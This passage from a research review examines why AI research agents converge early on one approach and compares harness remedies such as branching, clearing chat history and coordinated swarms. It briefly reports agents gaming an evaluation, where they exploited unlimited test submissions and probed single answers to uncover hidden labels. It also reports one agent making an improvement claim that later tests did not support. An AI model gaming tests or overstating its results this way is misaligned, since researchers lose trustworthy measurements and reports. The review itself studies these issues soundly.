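| Variety | Architectures planned in the first five drafts | Clusters of programs over the whole run |
| Budget | 24 hours | 100 experiments of up to 40 minutes each |
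| Model | DeepSeek R1 in the controlled test | GPT-5.4 |
| Result | Share of runs that win a medal | Size of the improvement |
| Variety changed on purpose | Yes | No |

The best-supported explanation is that variety mainly helps agents avoid complete failure. In the Kaggle tasks, an agent that never finishes a program gets nothing, and this happened more often when its ideas were alike. In *FML-bench*, the agent has a working program from the start. Between 11 and 27 percent of steps failed, depending on the agent, but each failure wasted only one experiment. If so, variety should help a lot in the Kaggle tasks and only a little in *FML-bench*. This would also help to explain why AIRA, whose variety was useful in the Kaggle tasks, came last in *FML-bench*.

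The two studies may also measure different kinds of variety. Choosing between boosted trees and a neural network for a first draft can decide the whole run. In *FML-bench*, most changes were to losses, optimisers, training schedules and other parts of the learning procedure. Replacing a loss function can be a new idea but alter only a few lines, so a comparison of entire programs may put both versions in the same cluster. Nobody has applied both measures to the same runs, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from this.

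A stronger model may have less need to try different methods in case one fails, but we can't tell from these results, because the model wasn't the only thing that changed. Repeating the DeepSeek R1 experiment with GPT-5.4 would test this directly. *FML-bench* ran Autoresearch with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and no single measure of search behaviour explained which model did best.

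The relationship between variety and results differs between problems, even when variety is measured the same way. Lin and colleagues measured how varied the code was in the first quarter of each run. On the shape-packing problem, variety had a weak positive correlation with the final score (0.15), and on the knapsack problem it had none. Among shape-packing runs that used one search method, the correlation was negative (−0.24).

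Variety has a more direct benefit when the task is to produce a collection of results. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), agents develop signals for predicting investment returns, and a signal can enter the final pool only if it isn't too similar to those already there. Across 28 runs, pools tended to score higher when the ideas within a round were less similar (rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score). The runs came from only four models, so differences in ability may explain part of this. But because the rule excludes signals that are too similar, repeating one adds nothing to the pool, however good the signal is.

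## Why does a long run stay with its first approach, and what moves it?

A run that lasts for days has time to try many kinds of solution, but long runs often settle on one early and spend the rest of their budget refining it. The model's habits are part of the reason. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the harness also contributes, because the agent works from a growing record of its own refinements and has only one program to edit.

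### A growing record and a single program

A language model writes each step as a continuation of the text in its context. *AgentGA* (2026) describes an autoresearch loop in which every turn adds a message, a tool call with its result, or both, and the model rereads the whole context before the next turn. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces it with a summary. After fifty adjustments to a convolutional network, the context contains little else, so the most likely next step is another adjustment. Switching to a different approach would take several rounds of rewriting, each an unlikely continuation.

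Keeping a single program causes a different problem. The keep-or-discard rule turns the search into hill climbing, so the agent can only reach a program through a series of changes that each improve on the last. If a new approach starts out worse, the agent discards it before tuning it.

Virk and colleagues changed both features at once, so their results can't show how much each one matters. Cai and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, came closer to separating their effects.

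### Eight runs, five idea basins

Each of the eight runs on the contest problem p171 stayed mostly within one idea basin, a region of similar solutions, but the runs covered five basins in total. Their scores remained far apart even after much more computing. Cai and colleagues wanted to know whether the weaker runs were taking the same approach as the stronger ones more slowly or taking a different approach.

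To map the runs, the researchers took the plain specifications of up to 51 programs from each run. The language model that had written the specifications compared them in threes, judging whether program A's approach was closer to B's or to C's. Most maps used 6,375 of these judgments. A fitting procedure then placed each program as a point on a two-dimensional map, so that A was nearer to whichever program the model had judged more similar, as far as two dimensions allowed.

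Cai and colleagues held back a fifth of the judgments to test the maps. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85 percent of these judgments on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A rule that always treats programs from the same run as more alike agreed with only 56 percent, partly because it doesn't apply when all three programs come from one run.

This shows that the maps reproduce the model's judgments well, but not that the judgments are right, since the same model wrote the specifications and compared them. The count of five basins is also less certain than the general pattern. It comes from k-means, which sorts points into however many groups the analyst requests, and the boundaries were less sharp with a second mapping method.

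The agent was able to find the better approaches to p171, since it did so in some runs. The scoring didn't force the weaker runs to keep their approaches either, because only the best score counted and an agent could submit worse programs along the way without penalty.

### Fork-and-flush

Cai and colleagues' remedy, fork-and-flush, combines branching with clearing the chat history:

1. Start four agents in empty workspaces and give each about 6 percent of the budget.
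2. Keep the agent with the highest score and let it continue alone until the run has used 33 percent of the budget.
3. Copy its files into four branches, each with an empty chat history, and give each branch about 6 percent of the budget.
4. Continue from the branch with the highest score and discard the other three.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at 66 percent, then let the winner use whatever is left.

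The result is the best score any agent reached at any point. The nine discarded branches use about 54 percent of the budget, leaving about 46 percent for the work that led to the final program. Best-of-4 splits the budget evenly over four separate runs, so 75 percent goes to runs that are discarded.

The researchers compared these methods with a single long run on 13 tasks, at equal cost. They used GPT-5.6-terra for 11 tasks and GPT-5.5 for the other two. To average across tasks, they rescaled each task's scores so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, best-of-4 0.54 and the single run 0.47. Fork-and-flush had the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks.

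Cai and colleagues describe this as a 66 percent improvement over a single run, but that figure depends on the rescaling, which can make a tiny difference in the original scores look large. The original scores show how uneven the gains were:

| Task | Single run | Best-of-4 | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest AHC014 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 57.5 |
| Ordering 1,000 items at the lowest hidden cost | 24.6 | 26.2 | 49.5 |
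| Finding the source of groundwater pollution | 64.6 | 76.5 | 85.9 |
| Programming contest p171 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Packing shapes made of joined squares | 88.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Placing relay stations | 72.6 | 72.7 | 72.8 |
| Breaking 200 encryption puzzles | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |

The single, uninterrupted run had the highest average on the encryption puzzles, where the score is the number solved. Branching without clearing the chat averaged 147.0, and clearing without branching averaged 148.4. This suggests that one long, continuous effort works best on this task.

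On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately. The rescaled averages were:

| | Chat history kept | Chat history cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One line of work | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four branches, best one kept | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Clearing the chat without branching is the most direct test of whether accumulated context holds a run back. It raised the average score overall, but the mean rose on six tasks and fell on five. The largest gain was on another contest problem, p150, where the mean went from 123.5 to 160.8, well above the 129.7 for full fork-and-flush. Branching alone raised the mean more reliably, on ten of the eleven tasks.

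A fresh start is probably risky, because the agent may move to a worse approach as easily as to a better one. With four branches, the harness can try several fresh starts and keep the best result. Some of these differences will be due to chance, though, because each method had only about five runs on each task.

The fork-and-flush run on the shape-packing task made a successful jump. Cai and colleagues measured distances on the map in units of the typical step between consecutive submissions in a single run. After the first quarter of the budget, no single run moved more than 4.4 units at once. When the fork-and-flush run branched for the last time, one branch moved 43 units with its first submission. That branch later scored 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

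The other three branches also had empty chat histories, but each moved at most one unit. They had inherited the same program, and reading it may have been enough to keep them on the same approach even after the conversation was cleared.

Telling an agent to change its approach had no measurable effect on which branch won. In each later round, two of the four branches had instructions to choose a different approach, even if the score fell at first. These branches won 81 of 178 rounds, or 46 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if the instructions had no effect. The instructions may still have made the programs more varied, which this count doesn't measure.

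Waiting for a run to get stuck before branching also worked badly. In early trials, the harness branched only when the score stopped improving, and 15 of 25 runs used up their budgets before that happened. Small improvements kept delaying the branch, so a run that was slowly refining a poor approach did not count as stuck. The final version therefore branches on a fixed schedule.

### What should an agent forget?

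Even if a long record holds an agent back, summarising the record can leave the agent committed to one approach. The agents in Cai and colleagues' single runs had their chat histories summarised from time to time, and they still stayed in their basins.

Discarding old results can also hurt performance, so a harness should not simply throw away its record of past experiments. The reopenable digests that Tam and colleagues tested gave the best scores in all six combinations of three models and two sets of tasks. They beat dropping the oldest attempts by 8.6 percent on average, while a running summary gained only 0.3 percent. These figures measure performance rather than variety, so the digests may have helped agents refine one approach instead of finding new ones.

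Both findings make sense if a run's results are worth keeping but the conversation that produced them often isn't. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built on this principle. The harness stores programs and scores outside the chat and starts a new session for every step, showing each agent only what it needs for that step.

CORAL, a system in which several agents share notes, made its last improvement on one task after 231 million tokens but kept running until it had used a billion. Its agents repeatedly declared their programs optimal and stopped. When the harness restarted them, it resumed the conversations in which they had decided to stop, so they stopped again. In 98 percent of the last 1,500 sessions, the agents ran no tools.

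Zhang and colleagues did not test a version of their system that kept conversations instead of starting fresh sessions, so they can't say how much the fresh sessions contributed. They did test a version in which the working agents could read the full record of experiments and one another's latest programs. On a task of making a program run in fewer processor cycles, this version finished at 1,336 cycles, while the normal version averaged 1,112. But that was one run, and the agents may have done worse because they copied each other rather than because they had too much to read.

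In open-ended research, clearing the chat alone seems less likely to change an agent's approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that each spent about six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. A software fault forced the harness to clear that agent's session five times and the other's 14 times. After each reset, the agent resumed with its project files and a short note about the error. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day.

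The agents could also have given the problem to helpers that knew nothing about the failed attempts, but they rarely used helpers to start again. The resets in the two runs were accidental and offered no competing branches to choose from, so they resemble the less dependable half of fork-and-flush. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent had many of the same faults but spent most of its time trying different hypotheses, so early commitment may depend on the model or harness.

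An outer loop that rejects an agent's attempts to finish can prolong its search, but doesn't guarantee a better result. The agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to stop at the first mechanism it could defend. Rewording the prompt led it to combine mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one shallow pass. Adding the outer loop made it search further, though in one of those runs the extra search found nothing better than the starting program.

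### SwarmResearch

Virk and colleagues designed SwarmResearch to address both the growing record and the single program. A coordinating agent called the Shepherd launches other agents and gives each its own branch of the code. A branch can start from the original program, any earlier agent's program, or a combination of several. An approach that scores badly at first therefore remains available for a later agent to develop.

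The Shepherd launches two kinds of agent. Explorers start with an empty chat and instructions to try a fundamentally new idea. Optimizers inherit the conversation behind an existing program and refine it. Each agent sees only its own branch's history, because agents that share a memory can all abandon their own ideas for whichever idea is leading. The Shepherd receives a summary from every agent and may tell explorers what others have tried, but not what to try next.

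Virk and colleagues added that restriction because the Shepherd could get stuck on a few ideas and pass them on to all the agents. Without detailed instructions, it also tended to eventually move every agent to the leading approach. Adding a coordinator can therefore shift the source of the narrowing from the agents to the coordinator.

Virk and colleagues compared SwarmResearch with CORAL and with EvoX, which evolves programs, on 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and programming contests. All three systems used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers count SwarmResearch as better than or comparable to both rivals on 13 tasks. It had the best score on ten, tied for the best on two, and was about 0.001 percent behind CORAL on another. Some of its wins were equally narrow, such as 2.635996 against 2.635985 for packing circles. SwarmResearch came last on the other two tasks, which CORAL won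 by refining strong approaches more thoroughly.

Each system attempted each task only once. Eight runs of one agent on p171 differed by more than 30 points, so a single run is weak evidence of which system is better on any one task. The pattern over 15 tasks is stronger evidence, but EvoX spent about half as much per task as the others and, according to Virk and colleagues, seems to work better with GPT models.

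SwarmResearch's typical change affected 3.2 times as many lines of code as CORAL's and 1.7 times as many as EvoX's. This fits the claim that it tried bolder ideas, although a large change can also implement an old idea.

Virk and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with three runs per setting. They gave agents built on MiniMax-M2.5 a total of 60 attempts at each of five tasks and varied how many agents worked in parallel. On four tasks, the best arrangement had more agents than rounds, such as 20 agents for three rounds. The widest arrangement, 30 agents for two rounds, was never the best. A coordinator that chose only the starting program for each new attempt beat the best fixed arrangement on four of the five tasks. The coordinator ran on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but could not pass on ideas of its own.

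The most impressive result came from making a language model generate text faster. The agents, now built on Claude Opus 4.8, started with a working version of speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them. This version was already 1.68 times as fast as ordinary generation, in which the large model writes every token.

| System | Speed compared with ordinary generation | Accuracy on 100 new problems |
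|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 1.00 | 65.8% |
| Plain autoresearch | 1.80 | 65.8% |
| CORAL | 2.26 | 58.4% |
| SwarmResearch | 4.58 | 60.6% |

Plain autoresearch hardly improved on the starting program. SwarmResearch's largest gain came from processing several texts together, an idea its 23rd agent tried on a fresh branch from the original program. By then, other agents had put a lot of work into relaxing the checks on the small model's guesses. A run with only one program could easily have missed the idea.

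SwarmResearch had an advantage in this comparison because its 11-hour search followed an 11-hour analysis of the starting program, while the others searched for about 12 hours. SwarmResearch lost some accuracy, mostly because more answers exceeded the length limit.

The winning idea was not new to the field either, since standard software for running language models already processes multiple texts together. Virk and colleagues found that the attempts they could not trace to earlier work performed poorly. In one, the agent reported that a new way of accepting guesses had raised the acceptance rate, but further tests did not support this. The researchers conclude that the harness leads agents to try more approaches without making them more inventive, so most attempts are still variations on known ideas.

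Later tests by other researchers gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues ran SwarmResearch three times on the task of reducing processor cycles, using Codex with GPT-5.5. It averaged 1,276 cycles and CORAL averaged 1,350, but the standard deviation across each system's runs was about 134 cycles, so the difference could be due to chance. In one run of each system with Claude Code, SwarmResearch's solution took 1,243 cycles, more than CORAL's (1,130) or EvoX's (1,153).

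Zhang and colleagues' system did better than all three in both settings. Its coordinator assigns specific experiments, which the Shepherd may not do. Without those assignments, progress slowed, partly because agents repeated one another's work. A ban on suggesting ideas may protect variety but reduce performance, at least when the coordinator starts each round without its earlier conversation.

### After a bold attempt fails

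Even an agent that tries something new may not do so again if the first attempt fails. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) followed one agent through about a hundred experiments over ten weeks, using 2,400 GPU hours. The agent's task was to design an image-classifying transformer that could compare only channels, the different features that a network computes across the whole picture. Most image transformers compare different places in the picture instead. The agent worked under the keep-or-discard rule.

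The first change the agent tried raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, about four fifths of the total gain on the first dataset. It kept 9 of its first 13 changes. It kept only 6 of the next 29, and those 6 added an average of 0.17 points each. The agent continued to propose plausible adjustments of the same kind after they had stopped working.

After an especially bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several experiments, even though its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It tried bold ideas again only after the researchers prompted it. In the two later phases, it always built on the current best design and never went back to a discarded one.

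The last phase contains the clearest example. The agent had gained 0.26 points with a more efficient way of comparing channels, and its next five experiments, all variations on that component, failed. During these experiments, it wrote in its log that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation. The sixth experiment used a different mechanism but also failed, and the researchers ended the project.

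Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the agent's habit of building on its best design mainly to the harness, which kept only one design. They attribute its retreat after failed bold attempts to the model, because no rule required it. The effects of the harness and the model are hard to separate in a single run. The agent reread its log at the start of each session, so the record of a failure could have caused the retreat even if the model has no general aversion to risk. Retreating may also have been reasonable, since a failed bold idea is some evidence that similar ideas will fail. To test these explanations, researchers would have to make some agents continue with bold attempts after a failure and compare the results.

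After the first 42 experiments, the researchers gave the agent access to research papers and revised its instructions to encourage changes to the code. The share of experiments that changed code, and not just settings, then rose from 5 to 76 percent. The success rate rose only slightly, from 36 to 38 percent, but the best accuracy rose from 95.1 to 96.6 percent. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the improvement can't be credited to the papers alone.

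Safdar and Saadeldin suggest keeping several leading designs in parallel, a simple form of the archives used in quality-diversity search. They also propose reserving every k-th experiment for a mechanism the agent has not tried, even if it expects the mechanism to fail. A failed attempt would then not delay the next one. They have not tested either idea, but fork-and-flush already uses a similar rule, because its second fork runs even if the first found nothing better.

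## Do agents that share their results become more alike?

A team of agents can follow several approaches at once, but sharing results may lead them all to the same one. Suppose four agents are building a classifier, and one of them posts a program based on boosted trees that is 90 percent accurate. The other three can copy it and skip the experiments that have already failed. But one of them may have a neural network at 86 percent that would reach 94 percent after another day of tuning. If that agent switches to boosted trees, the team misses the better method.

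Agents can also be alike before they share anything, because they run on the same model. When a team's work is similar, the remedy depends on whether the agents copied each other or already had the same habits.

### Nine agents with a shared forum

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had a team of nine agents work on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it, an open problem in AI safety. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

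In the main task, a model has to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. A weak teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labels the training examples and makes some mistakes. The agents have to find a way to train a stronger student, Qwen3-4B-Base, without seeing the correct labels. Their score is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (a − a_weak) / (a_true − a_weak),

where a is the student's accuracy under the new method, a_weak is the teacher's accuracy, and a_true is the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 percent of the time, a method that reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

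Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents, all Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, posted findings to a shared forum and could download the others' code.

This comparison favours the agents. The people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions to the test as often as they liked. Some agents exploited the unlimited submissions by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored highest. Others changed their answer on a single example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

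### Assigned directions and entropy collapse

Wen and colleagues also compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the directed team started with a different, loosely described research direction, while those in the undirected team chose their own. The directed team improved much faster and finished with a higher PGR.

To track variety, the researchers had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven method families: self-training, ensembles, distillation, data filtering, confidence weighting, loss functions, unsupervised elicitation, curricula, methods that use the model's internal activity, evolutionary methods, and a category for everything else. They calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the active agents were pursuing at each point. If nine agents started in nine different families, and six ended up in self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions,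 while the other three remained in separate families, the entropy would fall from 3.17 to 1.45 bits.

The undirected team soon settled on a few families of methods, with self-training prominent among them. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse. The directed team's methods stayed more varied, though this is partly due to the experiment's design, since its agents were told to start in different places.

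There was only one team per condition, so the difference in scores could be due to chance. The confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling individual agents, which treats them as independent even though they read the same forum. One lucky early post could have helped a whole team. The directions may also have contained useful hints, which would have improved the directed team's scores even if its agents had not been more varied. Giving each of several teams one good direction, shared by all nine of its agents, would help separate these explanations.

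The results from different families suggest that the less obvious directions were worth trying. A method that combined an evolutionary search with signals from inside the student reached 0.93, one that modelled the teacher's mistakes reached 0.78, and one that trained first on the teacher's most confident labels reached 0.68. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

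It is less clear how useful the discoveries are elsewhere. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but a second one worked only on mathematics. In Anthropic's production training system, the method that had scored 0.78 raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they measured the model's preferences too crudely, but the trial gives no clear evidence of a benefit at that scale.

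Both teams had the forum, so the comparison can't show whether the undirected agents copied each other or simply favoured the same ideas. A test during development suggests they favoured the same ideas. Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, when there was no leader or shared result to copy, and that pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training.

### Four agents, one dataset

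*Athanor* lets readers follow both kinds of convergence in one team. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight graphics chips, spent 104 hours post-training a raw language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They could use public data but no outside teacher model. The model's average score on six tasks rose from 16.1 to 66.1, about level with the 66.4 of an official post-trained version.

Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same main source of training data, a public collection of worked reasoning called AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. It made up 76 to 87 percent of the public examples in each agent's first training mixture. The environment offered 447 datasets. Over the whole campaign, the agents examined 43 of them and used 27. No agent ran a controlled comparison between the main dataset and an alternative.

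At that stage, the agents were not building on one another's work. In the first 15.8 hours, they wrote no notes for teammates and fetched none of their teammates' models. They did read one another's files 37 times, so some early copying is possible. But the simplest explanation for the choice of dataset is that four copies of the same AI model, given the same goal and tools, tended to pick the same familiar source.

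The agents began copying each other at hour 15.8, when the operator told them that the final result would be the team's best submission. The first agent fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds later. By the end, the agents had fetched 57 models from each other and written 160 versions of their shared notes. Of the 32 models they evaluated after hour 84, 28 contained training by all four agents. By the fourth day, all four were refining the same model and merging in each other's variants of it, mostly by averaging the models' weights.

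Sharing did spread useful discoveries. Agent 3 noticed that its model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next token, as most of the tests required. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not fix this because it used randomly sampled answers, which rarely had this problem. Agent 3 therefore generated a quarter of the practice answers by always choosing the most likely token. All four agents adopted this change within six hours, and one of them then raised its score from 52.2 to 56.5.

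Merging helped too. Among the final model's ancestors, the best one trained by a single agent scored 61.7, and merges across agents reached 65.5. In single experiments, averaging two equally strong models with different training histories added two to three points. That benefit depends on the models being different, so it gradually shrinks as merging continues.

Progress slowed as the models became more closely related. The team reached a score of about 60 within the first day, after spending $2,400 on computing and model use. The remaining six points cost about $8,000. In the last two days, none of the steps that led to the final model added new training data. The lack of variety may explain part of this slowdown, but early gains are usually easier, and there was no comparison team that worked without sharing.

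### Why the attempts to diversify failed

At hour 36, Agent 3 noticed that every model in the team depended on the same dataset. It went back to the raw model and trained a new one on other data to make the merges more varied. The new model's score stayed near 55 while the team's best was near 62, and merging it into the main line lowered the score on logic puzzles, so Agent 3 dropped it. Agent 3 also dropped a second alternative, trained on shorter examples, because it scored lower too.

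These results don't show that the main dataset was best. The agents abandoned each alternative after one round of experiments, whereas four agents had spent a day and a half improving the main line. Agent 3's first model trained on the main dataset had scored only 49.7. Tuning each alternative for as long would have taken a lot of time, and an agent trying to raise the score as quickly as possible had little reason to do it.

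The failures also show why variety is hard to restore late. A new approach competes with everything the team has already built, and the merging steps were designed for models that resembled each other. If one of the four agents had started with different data in the first hour, its model would have competed with three others at the same stage of development.

### Similar choices without copying

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives simpler examples of agents that make the same choice. According to the study, agents differ only in their model, harness and context, so agents that share all three behave very similarly even when they have many options.

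In one trial, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In another, each agent in a group had to make something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. They could talk to each other but still chose similar projects and ran into similar failures. Anthropic had no human groups for comparison, though 18 people would be unlikely to choose the same branch name.

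Discussion can also fail to bring out existing differences between agents. In a separate experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 percent of trials, and groups built on the other models in only 17 to 36 percent. When groups chose wrongly, the agents had either not shared their private facts or not given them enough weight.

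*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) varied the agents' starting points separately from their communication. Sixteen agents built on gpt-oss-120b searched for the highest payoff on a grid of 101 by 101 squares. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a square and saw what three neighbours had found. The experiment used eight networks, and findings could spread faster through some than through others.

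Without further instructions, the agents tended to start at the centre of the grid. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first square at random raised the group's payoff by more than three times the estimated difference in payoff between the networks. Faster networks gave significantly better results only when the agents started at random, probably because fast communication is only useful when agents have found different things. The agents also copied poorly, as their copying depended more on where their neighbours were than on the payoffs there.

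### Who talks to whom

Research on human groups is mixed on how much communication helps. As He and colleagues recount, a simulation by Lazer and Friedman predicted that slower networks would do better on hard problems because they preserve variety. Mason and Watts then ran the grid search with people and found that faster networks did better, perhaps because people copy each other only partly. Later work by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found that occasional communication can beat constant contact. For AI agents, the review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) favours moderately sparse connections, which spread useful information without passing every error to everyone.

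In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of organizing agents to write research proposals. In the basic design, three agents built on DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic and wrote one proposal together. The researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. They measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different proposals by taking into account how similar they are.

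In one arrangement, the agents wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's. In another, they worked in small subgroups that changed every round. The first arrangement produced the most varied contributions at the start of the discussions, while the subgroups kept criticising one another for longer. Chen and colleagues conclude that protecting agents' independence consistently leads to more varied ideas.

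Their own follow-up experiments contradict this for blind writing. When agents played senior researchers, their proposals on one topic had an average effective number of 2.67 after blind writing and 3.13 after an open discussion in which everyone saw the full history. When agents played new PhD students, there was no clear difference (2.20 and 2.24). On GPT-5.1, blind writing scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 and 2.82 for two versions of open discussion.

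The results may conflict because one measure is of variety within a group and the other is of variety between groups. Three agents that write without seeing each other's work can disagree and still bring the model's usual ideas to every discussion. In an open discussion, a chance remark may lead each group to different ideas. An operator who runs many separate teams should therefore compare the teams' final projects as well as the messages within each team.

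The evidence about leaders has a similar problem. In one comparison, groups with a senior leader scored 2.29 and groups without one scored 3.09. But another comparison in the same study implies a score of about 1.66 for the leaderless groups, which would reverse the result. The transcripts give clearer evidence that leaders shape the discussion. Under a leader, the other agents' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening in groups of students. Explicit disagreement was very rare. But the leader assigned the topics, so some of this agreement was agents following instructions.

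### When sharing helps the search

A team can adopt a common method and still find better solutions than agents working alone. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), which compares teams with equal numbers of independent agents. Each agent on a team is instructed to claim a distinct approach and to post both successes and failures in a shared log. An agent may adopt a teammate's approach only if its result is clearly better, and must then keep at least one meaningful variation of its own.

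One task was to make the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. Four agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 96 hours. They started with four different kinds of method, but when one produced a program of 5,329 bytes, the other three adopted its design within ten minutes. They then improved different parts of it and eventually reached 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four independent agents and 2,461 for the best known human solution. One branch that had fallen behind at 1,993 bytes also contributed to the final program, because an agent combined its design with a teammate's.

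The agents here converged on a method family almost as completely as those in *Athanor*, but their result was excellent. They compared four approaches before converging and kept varying the components afterward.

Park and colleagues also found limits to sharing. On a set of puzzle games, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0 percent, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2 percent. (Newer models solve these games easily.) But when the researchers cut each team member's budget to a fifth in two of the games, the teams did worse than a single agent with the same total budget. Sharing also brought no advantage over independent attempts on a set of computer tasks where agents could not reliably tell which partial solution was better, a situation in which they may copy a worse one.

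A physics experiment suggests that sharing can also broaden a search. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 adjust a model of electrons to make an exotic quantum state more stable. In the first two hours, a team of 18 agents that shared results tried 38 distinct strategies, while two isolated agents tried 6 between them. However, the team had nine times as many agents and tried fewer strategies per agent, about 2.1 compared with 3.

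Large improvements required changing two kinds of setting together. Different agents had found the useful values for each kind, and the team combined their results. The team changed both kinds in 45 percent of its tests, compared with under 1 percent for isolated agents. It increased the measure of stability by a factor of 10.6, while six isolated agents on the same problem increased it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2.

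Sharing can also help agents divide the work. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately on assigned sections found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The agents sharing a forum had searched more widely, but within the assigned sections, both groups found about as many flaws for the same amount of computing.

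### Comparing the remedies

The most direct way to counter a shared starting habit is to assign each agent a direction. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, general directions worked much better than specific ideas written in advance, because many of the specific ideas were similar and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. An agent with only a general direction could change its plan after an early failure. Someone still has to supply a good list of directions, but code could then assign them with a weighted random draw.

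Delayed sharing gives each agent time to develop an approach before it sees the leading one. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), agents exchange conclusions only at the end of a research cycle, and the harness can periodically clear their history. But delay can only preserve differences that already exist. The *Athanor* agents had almost 16 hours before they began to exchange models, and they spent that time on the same main dataset. Delay should therefore work best when agents are also assigned different directions.

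Designers can also limit what agents see without isolating them. Virk and colleagues restrict each agent to the history of its own branch. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents ask their peers specific questions when they need help. In a simulated online shop, these agents overlapped slightly more than independent ones but together looked at more distinct products. On tasks in simulated apps, they were the most varied group and explored about as much as independent agents. Performance improved in both settings.

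A stricter proposal is to share failures but hide the leading solution. This should prevent agents from repeating mistakes without pulling them all towards one program. None of these experiments tests this on its own, but they suggest two problems. Hiding the leading solution would have kept the digit-recognition team from building on its best design. Sharing failures could also make agents give up on good ideas too early, since an idea may fail only because of a bug or a poor setting.

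One of Park and colleagues' agents, working on packing shapes made of joined squares, proposed placing each piece where it touched as many others as possible. The agent's own program was slow and hardly improved the score for half an hour. A teammate read the description, wrote a faster version without looking at the original code, and eventually raised the team's score from about 0.80 to over 0.90. A log that recorded only "tried, no improvement" would probably have discouraged that second attempt. To be useful, a record of failures needs to include what the agent tried and why it thinks the attempt failed.

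## Does rewarding novelty lead agents to new methods?

Assigning directions to agents or limiting what they share can keep them working on different methods, but each agent still tries to get the highest score. A search can also keep or reward programs for being different, even if they score badly. Most such techniques compare a program only with others from the same search, so a program can count as new even if it uses a textbook method.

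### Keeping the best program of each kind

Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution of each kind instead of only the best overall. Its best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in detail. The user chooses a score and a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each feature into ranges. Every combination of ranges is a cell in a map, and a cell holds at most one solution. The algorithm places some random solutions in the map and then repeats three steps:

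1. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its solution.
2. Change the copy, then measure its score and features.
3. Find the cell that matches those features. Store the new solution there if the cell is empty or if the new solution beats the one already in it.

Suppose the solutions are image classifiers, the score is accuracy, and the features are the type of network and its size:

| | Small | Large |
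|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88% | 93% |
| Transformer | empty | 90% |

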